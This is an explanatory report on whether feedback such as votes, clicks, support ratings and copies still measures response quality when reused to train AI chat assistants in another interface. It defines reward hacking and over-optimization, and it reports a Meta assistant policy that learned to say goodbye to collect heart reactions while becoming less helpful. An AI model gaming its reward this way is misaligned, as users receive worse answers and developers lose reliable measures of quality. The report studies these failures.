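# Whether reward signals transfer across interaction formats and interfaces

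## What is a reward signal, and what changes when it moves to another interface?

A *reward signal* is any number or label, such as a vote, click or rating, that developers use as a measure of how good a response is when training an AI chat assistant. To build an assistant like ChatGPT, developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text, fine-tune it on good example responses, and then run reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and each update makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT and mentions reward signals "from a variety of sources", which in one 2025 update included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

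A program can check some responses, such as the answer to a sum, but for most requests developers rely on human judgment. A lot of that judgment already exists in other products, as votes in forums, clicks in search engines and ratings in customer support. The product where people gave the feedback is the *source interface*, and the product whose model learns from it is the *target interface*. Developers have strong reasons to want to reuse this feedback, but it is an open question whether a signal from the source interface still identifies good responses in the target interface.

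The obvious reason to reuse existing feedback is cost. In *Lecture 8* of a course on these methods, Lambert puts a typical contract for human preference data at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown out. By contrast, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, built about 15 million training examples from votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users vote for free. Existing feedback also comes from people with a real need. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that paid annotators, who follow written guidelines, may not share everyday users' priorities. Lambert lists as an open question whether labels that people give at work carry over to end users at all. Feedback bought for the purpose therefore has its own transfer problem, and reusing old feedback differs less from buying new feedback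 than it may seem.

### From feedback to a score

The standard recipe is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Hired labelers saw two summaries of the same post and chose the better one. Each choice yields a *preference pair*, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the one the judge preferred. The team released more than 64,000 of these pairs.

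Other feedback must be converted first. Wang and colleagues took a forum question as the prompt, sampled two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and labeled the one with the higher net total as preferred. This preference is inferred from the two totals, and any given voter may not have compared the two answers; it is possible that none did.

Developers then fit a *reward model*, which scores responses that no person has judged. The usual design, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r for a prompt and a response. To turn scores into predictions about people, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

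P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a judge will choose A 73% of the time. Training then lowers a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. A label for B also produces a larger correction, narrowing the gap between the scores almost three times as much as a label for A widens it. These corrections cancel out when 73% of the labels favor A.

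The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 73%. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of combining several reward models, states more generally that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt, and a different constant for the next, does not change how well the model fits the data. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

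Raw scores from two interfaces can't be compared directly. If a reward model trained on forum votes gives a response 3.1 and another trained on support ratings gives it 1.4, the two numbers have no common zero or unit. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that judges pick the higher-scoring one. The gap is 2.2 when nine judges in ten pick it and 0.4 when six in ten do. An interface that captures the same tastes more noisily will therefore produce smaller gaps for the same responses.

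### Training and filtering against the score

The *policy* is the language model that developers train to produce responses the reward model scores highly. Left alone with that goal, it can drift a long way from the model it started as, so developers usually subtract a penalty. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the policy receives

R = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

for a response y to a prompt x, where π is the policy's probability of giving that response, π₀ is the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. Suppose β is 0.5 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the original model to give some response. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, the penalty is 1.15, and a response with a score of 1.2 keeps only 0.05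 of it.

Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. Their labelers had compared summaries that included the policy's own, so outputs near the original model resembled the reward model's training data. The penalty serves this second purpose less well when the reward model was trained on data from elsewhere. For example, a reward model trained on forum votes learned from answers typed by forum members, but the penalty holds the policy near the original assistant, which may never have written like them.

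Developers can also filter the policy's output without changing its weights. In *best-of-N sampling*, they draw N responses to a prompt and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. The first prompt's responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first is kept. Adding a constant to all four scores would not change this choice. If developers instead choose the five highest scores across all prompts, they take two responses from one prompt and none from another. Adding 0.5 to every score for the omitted prompt, which the Bradley-Terry formula permits, would give that prompt at least three of the five places.

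In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured the effect of such constants. They took responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, kept the 30% with the highest reward scores, and then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of responses. The subtraction doesn't change how responses to the same prompt are ranked, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six open reward models in the main test. This suggests that the constants carried some information about which prompts had good responses. The largest loss came in a model trained only on pairs, even though that training doesn't require scores to carry this information. The constants were useful within one dataset, but that doesn't justify pooling scores from two products.

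Both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling search for high scores, including those given by mistake. *Over-optimization* is training past the point where a higher reward score still means a better response. *Reward hacking* is when a policy raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward, without doing what the developers wanted. Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy may get high scores from the reward model on new prompts too, but those scores no longer reflect what users want.

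### One question in four interfaces

Git is a program that programmers use to keep successive versions of their files, and a commit is one saved version. The best answer to the common question "How do I undo my last git commit?" depends on whether the asker has shared the commit with colleagues, a detail missing from the question. If the commit exists only on the asker's machine, `git reset` moves the project back to an earlier commit and, as Sentry's *Undo the Most Recent Local Git Commits Safely* explains, leaves the files untouched by default. If the asker has already shared the commit, `git revert` is better. It adds a new commit that reverses the old one, and GitHub's *How to undo (almost) anything with Git* (2015) recommends it as the safest way to undo because it doesn't alter the history.

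People can bring this question to a forum, a search page, a code-hosting company's support chat, or an assistant. The table shows, in simplified form, the feedback each would collect.

| Interface | Who judges | What the judge sees | What the product records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Mostly later readers, sometimes the asker | Several answers by different people, with their vote totals | Upvotes and downvotes on each answer |
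| Search page | The searcher | Titles and short extracts from a list of pages | A click, perhaps also how soon the searcher came back |
| Support chat | The customer | A whole exchange with a support agent | A star rating for the exchange, if the customer leaves one |
| Assistant | The asker | One response written for this request, occasionally two side by side | A thumbs-up, a copied command or a follow-up message; often nothing |

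Votes, stars and thumbs are *explicit feedback*, judgments that users give on purpose. Clicks and copied commands are *implicit feedback*, behavior that the developer interprets as a judgment although nobody asked the user for one.

These records measure different things. Forum voters rate the text of an answer, often years after the question was asked. Searchers click before reading the page, so they are judging only its title and extract. Customers' star ratings cover the agent's manners and the waiting time as well as the command. Only the assistant's user reacts to a response addressed to them alone, and that user can write back "I already pushed it" (that is, shared it) and get a different response. Explicit reactions to assistants are also rare. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of messages in Meta's assistant received the heart-shaped "Love" reaction.

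### Four things that can shift

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on the forum's votes and uses it to train the assistant. Forum members write a tidy title for strangers, while the assistant's user pastes in an error message halfway through a conversation. This difference in requests is *prompt shift*. The responses the reward model must score also differ from its training data in author, length, layout or quality, which is *response shift*. For example, many different people write the forum's answers, while an assistant's responses tend to share one polished style.

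Researchers can produce these two shifts separately. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) creates a prompt shift by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, with the same labelers for both. It creates a response shift by keeping the prompts and having a different language model write the responses. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) used machine translation instead in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. Their reward model picked the preferred English summary 72.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when the prompts were translated into French, Spanish or German, and to 65.7% when the responses were translated. The reward model also became more overconfident when the responses changed, so its probabilities were a poor guide to its accuracy. They tested one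 fairly small reward model, and translation only roughly approximates a new interface, so the direction of the result seems more useful than its size.

*Feedback shift* is a change in how a judgment becomes a recorded label. It covers who sees the response, who reacts, and what the button means. Even small design choices can change the label. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that allows a tie with an eight-point scale that forces the judge to pick a side. A judge who finds both git answers equally good would record a tie on the first scale and a preference on the second.

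*Preference shift* means that people want different things from a response in the two interfaces. A forum reader may value an answer that covers every variant of the problem, since it will serve as a reference. Someone stuck on a task may want only the command that fits their case.

A developer can look for prompt and response shift by comparing text from the two products, without collecting new labels. Shifts in users' tastes and in what the feedback buttons mean are harder to identify, because the recorded feedback mixes the two. If forum members upvote a long answer with five ways to undo a commit and assistant users give it a thumbs-down, their tastes may differ, or the two buttons may mean different things. To find out which, someone has to ask both groups to make the same comparison.

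### Three senses of transfer

"The signal transfers" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may say little about the others.

*Ranking transfer* means that the reward model predicts which response users of the target interface prefer. To test it, a developer collects two assistant responses to the git question, asks assistant users which they prefer, and checks whether the forum-trained reward model scores that response higher. Random guessing would match the users' choice half the time.

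*Starting-point transfer* requires less of the source data and can work even when ranking transfer is poor. The developer trains the reward model on forum votes, fine-tunes it on a smaller set of judgments from assistant users, and compares it with a reward model trained only on the smaller set. Wang and colleagues used forum votes this way. For example, a reward model might learn from votes which git commands are dangerous, and the later labels could then correct its bias toward long answers.

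Developers ultimately care about *optimization transfer*, which means that a policy trained against the reward gets better by target users' own judgment. Accurate ranking does not guarantee this. Suppose one in a hundred responses to the git question confidently recommends the variant of `git reset` that also deletes the user's unsaved changes, and the reward model ranks these responses highest but orders all the others perfectly. It will be right on about 98% of random pairs, since few pairs contain a bad response. But a developer who runs best-of-N sampling with N = 100 will give the user a destructive command 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the hundred samples is bad.

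Something like this happens with real reward models, even when the interface stays the same. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model that predicted labelers' choices better than ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of overlap with a reference text. Moderate training against the reward model produced summaries that labelers liked, but further training produced worse ones.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict Love reactions from users of Meta's assistant. Across ten versions of the assistant, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. It therefore ranked whole versions very well, but the correlation does not measure how well it ranked single responses. They then trained policies on this reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. When the Love reward was weighted most heavily, users gave 28% more Love reactions,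 but the average score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. The share of responses containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, including in some conversations that had no reason to end. The policy had learned to say goodbye because users often leave a heart when they sign off.

That policy is an improvement when measured by heart reactions, but it scores worse on helpfulness. The helpfulness score also comes from a reward model, one trained on paid annotators' choices. To determine whether the policy is better, a developer would need a judgment from users other than the reaction used as the reward.

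## What do votes, clicks, watch time and support ratings measure?

The hearts in Meta's assistant partly reflected users saying goodbye. Most feedback is similarly mixed: an upvote, click or star rating depends on how good the text is, but also on whether the person sees it and feels like reacting. Good text may be just as good in another interface, but habits of seeing and reacting are specific to the product that collected the feedback. A developer who wants to reuse a label therefore needs to know how it was produced.

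### Forum votes

If V people read a forum answer, and a share u of them upvote it while a share d downvote it, its expected net score is

score = V × (u − d)

One answer to a question can get far more readers than another. Suppose 2,000 people read an early answer about undoing a commit and 1% upvote it, while 300 people read a better answer posted a year later and 3% upvote it. With no downvotes, the scores are 20 and 9. A developer who turns net scores into preference pairs would label the early answer as preferred.

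Sites widen this gap by putting popular items where more people see them. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the formula by which Reddit then ordered posts within a community:

log(upvotes − downvotes) − (age in minutes) / 750

With logarithms to base 10, a post needs ten times as many net votes to rank equally with one posted 12.5 hours later. To see how much placement matters, Stoddard looked at stories on Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers, that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. Whether such a story started on the first page depended largely on the scores and ages of the other stories at that moment. Stories that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that started on the second.

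Readers also see a comment's score, which may sway their votes. Ordinary voting records can't show whether it does, because a comment with a high early score may just be a good comment. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested this in a randomized experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, 101,281 comments randomly received an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or no added vote. MIT News reports that the upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate the comment favorably and raised its final average score by 25%. The downvote attracted more downvotes, but other readers added upvotes to correct it, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

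*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), a co-author's summary, addresses whether the fake upvote changed people's opinions or brought a more positive crowd to vote. The team followed the same users over time and found little sign of a different crowd, but the proportion of upvotes changed within groups of users. Dividing votes by page views to repair forum data would therefore correct for V but leave the influence on u in place.

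Developers can't correct for herding by subtracting a constant 25%, because the effect varied by topic. In the same experiment, comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed upward herding, while comments on economics, IT, "fun" and general news did not. IT is the closest of these topics to a programming forum, so herding may matter less for the git question than one would expect from the 25% figure.

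The effect of a vote also depends on the site's design. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) cast random votes on Reddit and checked the scores four days later. An upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11.02% on average, but they found no such herding for comments. A downvote lowered the scores of posts by 5.15% and comments by 37.4%, with no sign of the correction that Muchnik and colleagues had seen on a site with almost the same voting buttons. One plausible reason is that the earlier site sorted comments by time, whereas Reddit sorts them by score, so a downvoted comment moves down the page and readers who might have upvoted it may never see it.

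Stack Exchange, the source of many of the forum votes that developers use, displays each author's reputation and badges beside the answer. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) estimated how much such cues affect votes. They could not run an experiment on the site, so they used instrumental variables. This method finds a variable that affects votes only through the cue being studied, and uses the variation it causes in that cue in place of random assignment. Compared with their estimates, ordinary regression understated the effect of a gold badge by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 and that of starting position by a factor of up to 1.9. It overstated the effect of initial votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, as would be expected if early and late voters both respond to the same good answer. The results depend on the assumption that the chosen variables affect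 votes in no other way, which researchers can defend only by argument. The effects also varied across Stack Exchange communities.

A reward model whose only input is the text of an answer has no information about the badge or the position. If these were unrelated to the text, they would only add noise to the labels. But people with gold badges have written many answers and may share certain habits, such as using headings or a confident tone. The reward model could then learn to score those habits highly because of votes that were due to the badge.

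Votes still measure quality to some degree. In *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018), players of an online game saw two Reddit images with their titles but not their scores, and chose the one they preferred. Across 20,674 judgments on 400 pairs, about 50 per pair, most players preferred the higher-scoring image in 68% of pairs. When one image had a low score and the other was among the highest in its community, the figure was nearly 90%. The percentages don't carry over to git answers, because preferences among funny pictures may be less predictable. Still, a developer building preference pairs from votes has reason to trust wide score gaps more than narrow ones.

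Stoddard reached a somewhat more favorable conclusion, using a statistical model to estimate the score each story would have received if the same number of people had seen every story and scores had been hidden. The rank correlation between this estimate and the actual score was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 in five Reddit communities. These figures leave out the stories that almost nobody saw. Of about 5,000 stories submitted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. A high score is therefore decent evidence that people liked a story, but a story may score low just because almost nobody saw it. Dev and colleagues cite a finding that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them.

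Voters are also a small and unusual group. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) roughly estimates that 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view. Even a fair count would reflect that group's tastes, and later sections discuss whether assistant users share them.

### Clicks

Search engines have the same visibility problem in a form that is easier to write down. In an eye-tracking study first published in 2005, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2017), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, compared people's clicks on search results with manual judgments of relevance. They concluded that clicks are informative but biased. People are more likely to look at results near the top of the page, and they can't click on what they haven't looked at. The simplest model of this behavior is

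P(click) = P(examined) × P(relevant)

In this model, a result is "relevant" if the searcher would click it after looking at it. The model assumes that whether the searcher looks at a result depends only on its position.

Developers can try to avoid the bias by comparing results within a single search. If a searcher skips the first two results and clicks the third, a developer can infer that the third looked better than the first two. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) notes that such inferences are accurate but can only favor a lower result over a higher one, because the skipped results are always above the clicked one. A system that learns only from these comparisons tends to reverse the existing ranking.

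Their alternative is *inverse-propensity weighting*. The propensity is the probability that the searcher examined the result, and each click counts as one divided by that probability. Suppose searchers click result A 24% of the time in a position that they examine 80% of the time, and click result B 10% of the time in a position that they examine 20% of the time. Then

relevance of A = 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30

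relevance of B = 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50

In 1,000 searches, result A gets 240 clicks and result B gets 100, but B is the better result. Each click on A counts as 1.25 and each click on B as 5, so A's clicks add up to 300 and B's to 500.

The same weights let developers evaluate a new ranking using clicks from an old one. For every clicked result, they take its place in the new ranking, divide by the probability that the searcher examined it in the old ranking, and add up the results:

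estimated loss = Σ (new rank / probability of examination)

A lower total is better because it means that the results people wanted are nearer the top. The estimate is right on average because dividing by the probability that the searcher examines a result makes up for the times they don't. If the searcher examines a relevant result with probability p, that result adds its rank divided by p to the total when it is examined and nothing otherwise. On average, it adds p × (rank / p), which equals its rank.

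Reweighting clicks works only if every relevant result had some chance of being seen. If searchers never reach page five, reweighting can't recover their opinion of the results there. The developer must also know the propensities, which are the chances that searchers examine each position. Joachims and colleagues estimated them with a small experiment that moved results from lower positions to the top at random. If the same result gets clicks 24% of the time at the top and 6% of the time further down, searchers examine the top position four times as often, whatever they think of the result.

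Large weights also make the estimates less precise. With only 100 searches per figure in the example above, the standard error is about 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B, so the gap of 0.20 between A and B could easily be due to chance.

The model can also be wrong about why people click. Some searchers click the top result because they trust the search engine to put the best page first. Suppose that people who examine the top result click it every time it is relevant and 10% of the time it is irrelevant. With an examination rate of 80% and a true relevance of 0.30, the click rate is 0.8 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10), or 29.6%. Dividing by 0.8 gives a relevance of 0.37, which is too high. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proposes affine corrections, which subtract as well as divide. In this example, subtracting 0.08, the click rate of an irrelevant result, and dividing by 0.72 gives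 the true relevance of 0.30.

Each correction needs a number, such as the 80% or the 10%, that describes how people behave on one page. The numbers would be different on a phone that shows three results at a time. Even a perfect correction recovers only people's judgment of the title and extract.

### Watch time and other engagement

Video services and social feeds record what people do after the click. Watch time is the number of seconds before a viewer stops, and it depends heavily on the video's length. A viewer who abandons a ten-minute tutorial after four minutes has watched four times as much as one who finishes a one-minute clip that solves the problem. Dividing watch time by video length reverses the order, giving 40% for the tutorial and 100% for the clip, but it also favors short videos over long ones that people value. Neither measure distinguishes interested viewers from those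 who have stopped paying attention while the service automatically plays the next video.

Likes, replies and shares require more effort, but people may still react most to things they would rather not have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users based on predicted engagement, along with the latest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about individual tweets from both sets.

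Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological timeline. Hostility toward the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. When asked, users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them. The same people judged both timelines, so a difference in audience can't explain the result. Engagement and stated preference diverged within a single product, even without a change of interface.

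Stated preferences have their own drawbacks. The researchers also ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, which reduced anger and hostility but may have strengthened political echo chambers. People may also give the answer that sounds more respectable. The experiment shows that the two measures differ, but developers still have to decide which one an assistant should follow.

### Support ratings and "resolved" flags

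A customer-support rating seems to judge an answer more directly, but most customers don't leave one. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a help desk and 800 of them are satisfied. If 5% of the satisfied customers and 20% of the dissatisfied ones fill in the rating form, the company receives 40 good ratings and 40 bad ones. Its satisfaction score is 50%, although 80% of its customers were satisfied. If the company then moves the form from an email into the chat window and 20% of each group fills it in, the score rises to 80% without any change in the answers.

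This is *non-response bias*, and in principle the weights from the previous example would correct it. Dividing the 40 good ratings by 0.05 and the 40 bad ones by 0.20 recovers the original 800 and 200. But the company doesn't know those response rates, because it doesn't know how the silent customers felt. A search engine can learn where people look by moving results around, but the help desk has a harder problem because whether customers respond depends on the opinion it is trying to measure. Glenski and colleagues point out that people with strong feelings, good or bad, are the most likely to rate, and that people mean different things by five stars.

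The support ratings that customers do leave reflect the company's policy, the outcome and the wait, as well as the agent's manners. If a customer asks for a refund after the deadline, an agent who correctly explains that the company doesn't allow it may get one star, while an agent who wrongly promises the money may get five, because the customer rates the chat before finding out that the promise was wrong. A reward model given only the transcript would have to attribute all these influences to the agent's words.

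Support data also rarely contains two answers to the same request, whereas forum data has several answers to a single question. Each support rating comes from one customer with one problem, so a developer who pairs a five-star chat with a two-star chat is partly comparing an easy problem with a hard one.

A "resolved" flag seems closer to measuring whether the problem was solved, but its meaning depends on who or what sets it. An agent may set it to close the case. Software may set it after several days of silence, so a customer who fixed the problem looks the same as one who gave up. Someone who asked how to undo a commit, ran the wrong command and lost an afternoon's work might never return to complain, and the case would be recorded as a success.

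### Estimating who liked a response without reacting

Silence is ambiguous in an assistant too. A user who doesn't copy a response may have disliked it, or may have read it, been satisfied and moved on. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to separate these cases using only the reactions themselves. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a copy requires two things:

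copy = (user likes the response) × (user is inclined to react)

Each factor is 0 or 1, so there are four groups of users, and only one of them leaves a trace. ImplicitRM estimates two probabilities for every prompt and response. One is r, the probability that the user likes the response, and the other is t, the probability that the user is inclined to react. After a response that nobody copied, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

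r(1 − t) / (1 − rt)

The table shows this calculation for a response with r = 0.6 in two situations. Half of users are inclined to copy in one, as might happen with a git command, and only 5% in the other, as in casual conversation.

| Group | Recorded as | Probability after no copy, t = 0.5 | Probability after no copy, t = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it, inclined to copy | Copy | 0 | 0 |
| Likes it, not inclined to copy | Nothing | 0.43 | 0.59 |
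| Dislikes it, inclined to copy good responses | Nothing | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Dislikes it, not inclined to copy | Nothing | 0.29 | 0.39 |

If the user doesn't copy the git command, the probability that they liked the response falls from 0.60 to 0.43. In casual conversation, not copying barely changes the probability, because almost nobody copies anything there.

Training alternates between estimating the group probabilities for each response and adjusting two small networks. A language model with fixed weights turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers. Both networks read this list, and one outputs r while the other outputs t. The program then computes the group probabilities and uses them as labels. A copied response has a label of 1 for both networks. An uncopied git command from the table has a label of 0.43 for the network that estimates liking and 0.29 for the one that estimates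 the inclination to react. The program adjusts both networks toward their labels and then recomputes the probabilities.

"Unbiased" in the title refers to the average of these labels. In the git case, users copy 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5), which gives a label of 1. The other 70% of the time, the label is 0.43. The average is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.43, or 0.60, which is the true rate of liking. Treating every missing copy as a dislike would give an average of 0.30.

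The proof requires the group probabilities to be correct, which is a demanding condition. The data contain only copies, and the copy rate depends only on the product of r and t. A rate of 30% fits r = 0.6 and t = 0.5, r = 0.5 and t = 0.6, and r = 0.3 and t = 1 equally well. The two networks have the same design and input, so outside information is needed to determine which one estimates liking. In the main experiments, that information may have come from the fixed language model, which was itself a reward model, although ImplicitRM also beat the simplest method when the team used general-purpose models instead.

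Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets with explicit ratings. They divided the ratings into liked and disliked, simulated which users would react, and hid the other ratings. They then used R² to measure how well each method recovered the original labels. R² is the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for, so a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset and label | Missing reaction counts as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
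|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback, overall quality | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, severity of harm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating silence as dislike, and existing methods achieve much of it. ImplicitRM adds another 0.03 to 0.05. The choice of method matters most when reactions are rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM beat the simplest method by about 0.65 when 10% of liked responses got a reaction, and by 0.10 when 90% did. This is encouraging for assistants, where users seldom react.

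The team also trained two policies against the resulting reward models for 20 steps. On HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful answers, another language model judged the larger policy's responses safe 93% of the time with ImplicitRM and 84% with the simplest method. The training used no real users' reactions and no user judged the outcome, so this does not test optimization transfer. The R² results are about predicting preferences, but within a single dataset and with no change of interface.

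The simulation was also simpler than real behavior. It made users' inclination to react depend on whether they liked the response, then hid some positive reactions at random. It did not make users copy factual answers more often than casual conversation, although the paper uses that difference to justify the need for its method.

If the separation worked, a developer could transfer r to the new interface and discard t, which describes users' habits in the old one. If it fails, some of those habits end up in r. For example, users often copy commands from a code box. A reward model that counted this copying as a sign that users liked the answer would favor answers with code boxes even in an interface where nobody copies anything.

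Reusing t on another interface would also cause errors. Suppose the git command has r = 0.6 and t = 0.5 on a desktop computer, so users copy it 30% of the time. On a phone, where pasting into a terminal makes little sense, t might be 0.1 and the copy rate 6%. A developer who still used the desktop value of t would divide 0.06 by 0.5 and conclude that only 12% of phone users liked the command. In a voice interface with no copy button, t is zero, so the lack of a copy doesn't indicate whether the user liked the command.

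ImplicitRM makes two further assumptions that may hold in one product and fail in another. It treats every copy as a sign of approval and leaves accidental clicks to future work, so a programmer who pastes a faulty command into a bug report would count as satisfied. It also assumes that, for a given prompt and response, whether users like the response is independent of how inclined they are to react. But someone in a hurry may both prefer a short answer and be more inclined to copy it, and the text doesn't show who is in a hurry. Developers can check for such errors by asking a random sample of users, including those who did nothing with a response, whether they liked it.

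## Do people prefer different answers in different interfaces?

Users of two products might prefer different responses. This preference shift would limit how well a reward model trained on one product's feedback works in the other, even if that feedback recorded exactly which responses users liked. To measure the shift, researchers need people's choices from more than one interface, and most of the evidence so far comes from programming, web search and speech.

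### Votes in a code editor and in a chat window

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a request, read responses from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected similar votes through a code editor extension. It shows programmers two suggestions for the code at the cursor, one above the other. They press Tab to insert the upper suggestion or Shift+Tab to insert the lower one, and the extension records their choice as a vote. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on suggestions from ten models.

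The team ranked the models by these votes and compared the order with Chatbot Arena's. The rank correlation was 0.62 with the site's coding leaderboard and 0.48 with its general one. Spearman's formula for this correlation is

r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n³ − n)

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two leaderboards. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0. With ten models, 0.62 means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about 2.5 places, compared with about four places for two random orders.

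Ten models are too few to say much more than that. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.62, and −0.2 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.48, so the two correlations don't establish that chat votes about code predict editor votes better than chat votes in general do. Near-ties between models also lower the correlation. The editor votes divided the models into tiers of three, five and two. If both leaderboards had these tiers but the order within each tier were random, the correlation would average only 0.85.

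Even a perfect correlation would show only that people in both interfaces like the same models. Like the Love reactions in Meta's assistant, it would not establish ranking transfer, which concerns individual responses.

The voters were also working on different tasks. Every vote in the editor concerned a file of code, usually with a gap to fill. Only 40% of Chatbot Arena's coding requests include any code, and 2.6% ask the model to fill a gap in it. To see how much such differences matter, Chi and colleagues split the votes from the editor by task. The win rate changed by more than 16.6 percentage points in 14 of the 45 pairs of models when they compared front-end and back-end work with algorithm problems, but in only three pairs when they compared other programming languages with Python.

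Some of the 14 changes are probably noise. The average pair of models received 258 votes, and algorithm problems made up 18% of the data, so there were about 46 votes per pair on those problems, with a standard error of around 7 points. But the contrast between 14 and three suggests that the task matters, and here the interface was the same throughout. The correlation of 0.62 could therefore result from prompt shift, even if programmers want the same things in an editor as in a chat window.

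Researchers can partly control for differences in task mix by comparing votes on similar tasks. *BigCodeArena* (2025), in which people voted on code after running it, ranks ten models using 4,731 votes, then ranks them again with the execution environment or the programming language matched. These rankings can't isolate the effect of the interface, though, because every vote came from the same one.

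The editor affected how people voted, with users picking the upper suggestion 86% of the time. Chi and colleagues randomized the positions, so this habit favored no model, but it shrinks the measured differences between models. Suppose 72% of votes go to the upper suggestion regardless of quality, and the other 28% come from people who compare the two. If those people prefer one model 70% of the time, it will win only 56% of all votes. A developer who pooled editor votes with chat votes might mistake this feedback shift for a change in taste. They might conclude that programmers in an editor care less about the choice of model, when many of them had accepted the upper suggestion without comparing the two.

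### The same tasks with autocomplete or chat

Another way to deal with task mix is to assign the tasks. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave programmers tasks from a common set of 17 and analyzed results from 243 programmers. They randomly assigned most participants to autocomplete, a chat window or no AI help. They used three model families in both autocomplete and chat, in versions suited to each.

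| Model family | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat responses from which people copied code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% |

The three models rank in the same order in both columns. This is some evidence that people's preferences are similar in both interfaces, but two random orders of three models match one time in six, and the differences in the chat column were not statistically significant.

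People also seem to have disliked CodeLlama-34b for different reasons in autocomplete and chat. Of the autocomplete users who commented on it, 54% complained that it lacked context. In chat, users complained about its speed more than that of the other models, because it took about ten seconds to respond and the others took about five. A reward model trained only on the text would treat the effect of this delay as an effect of the wording.

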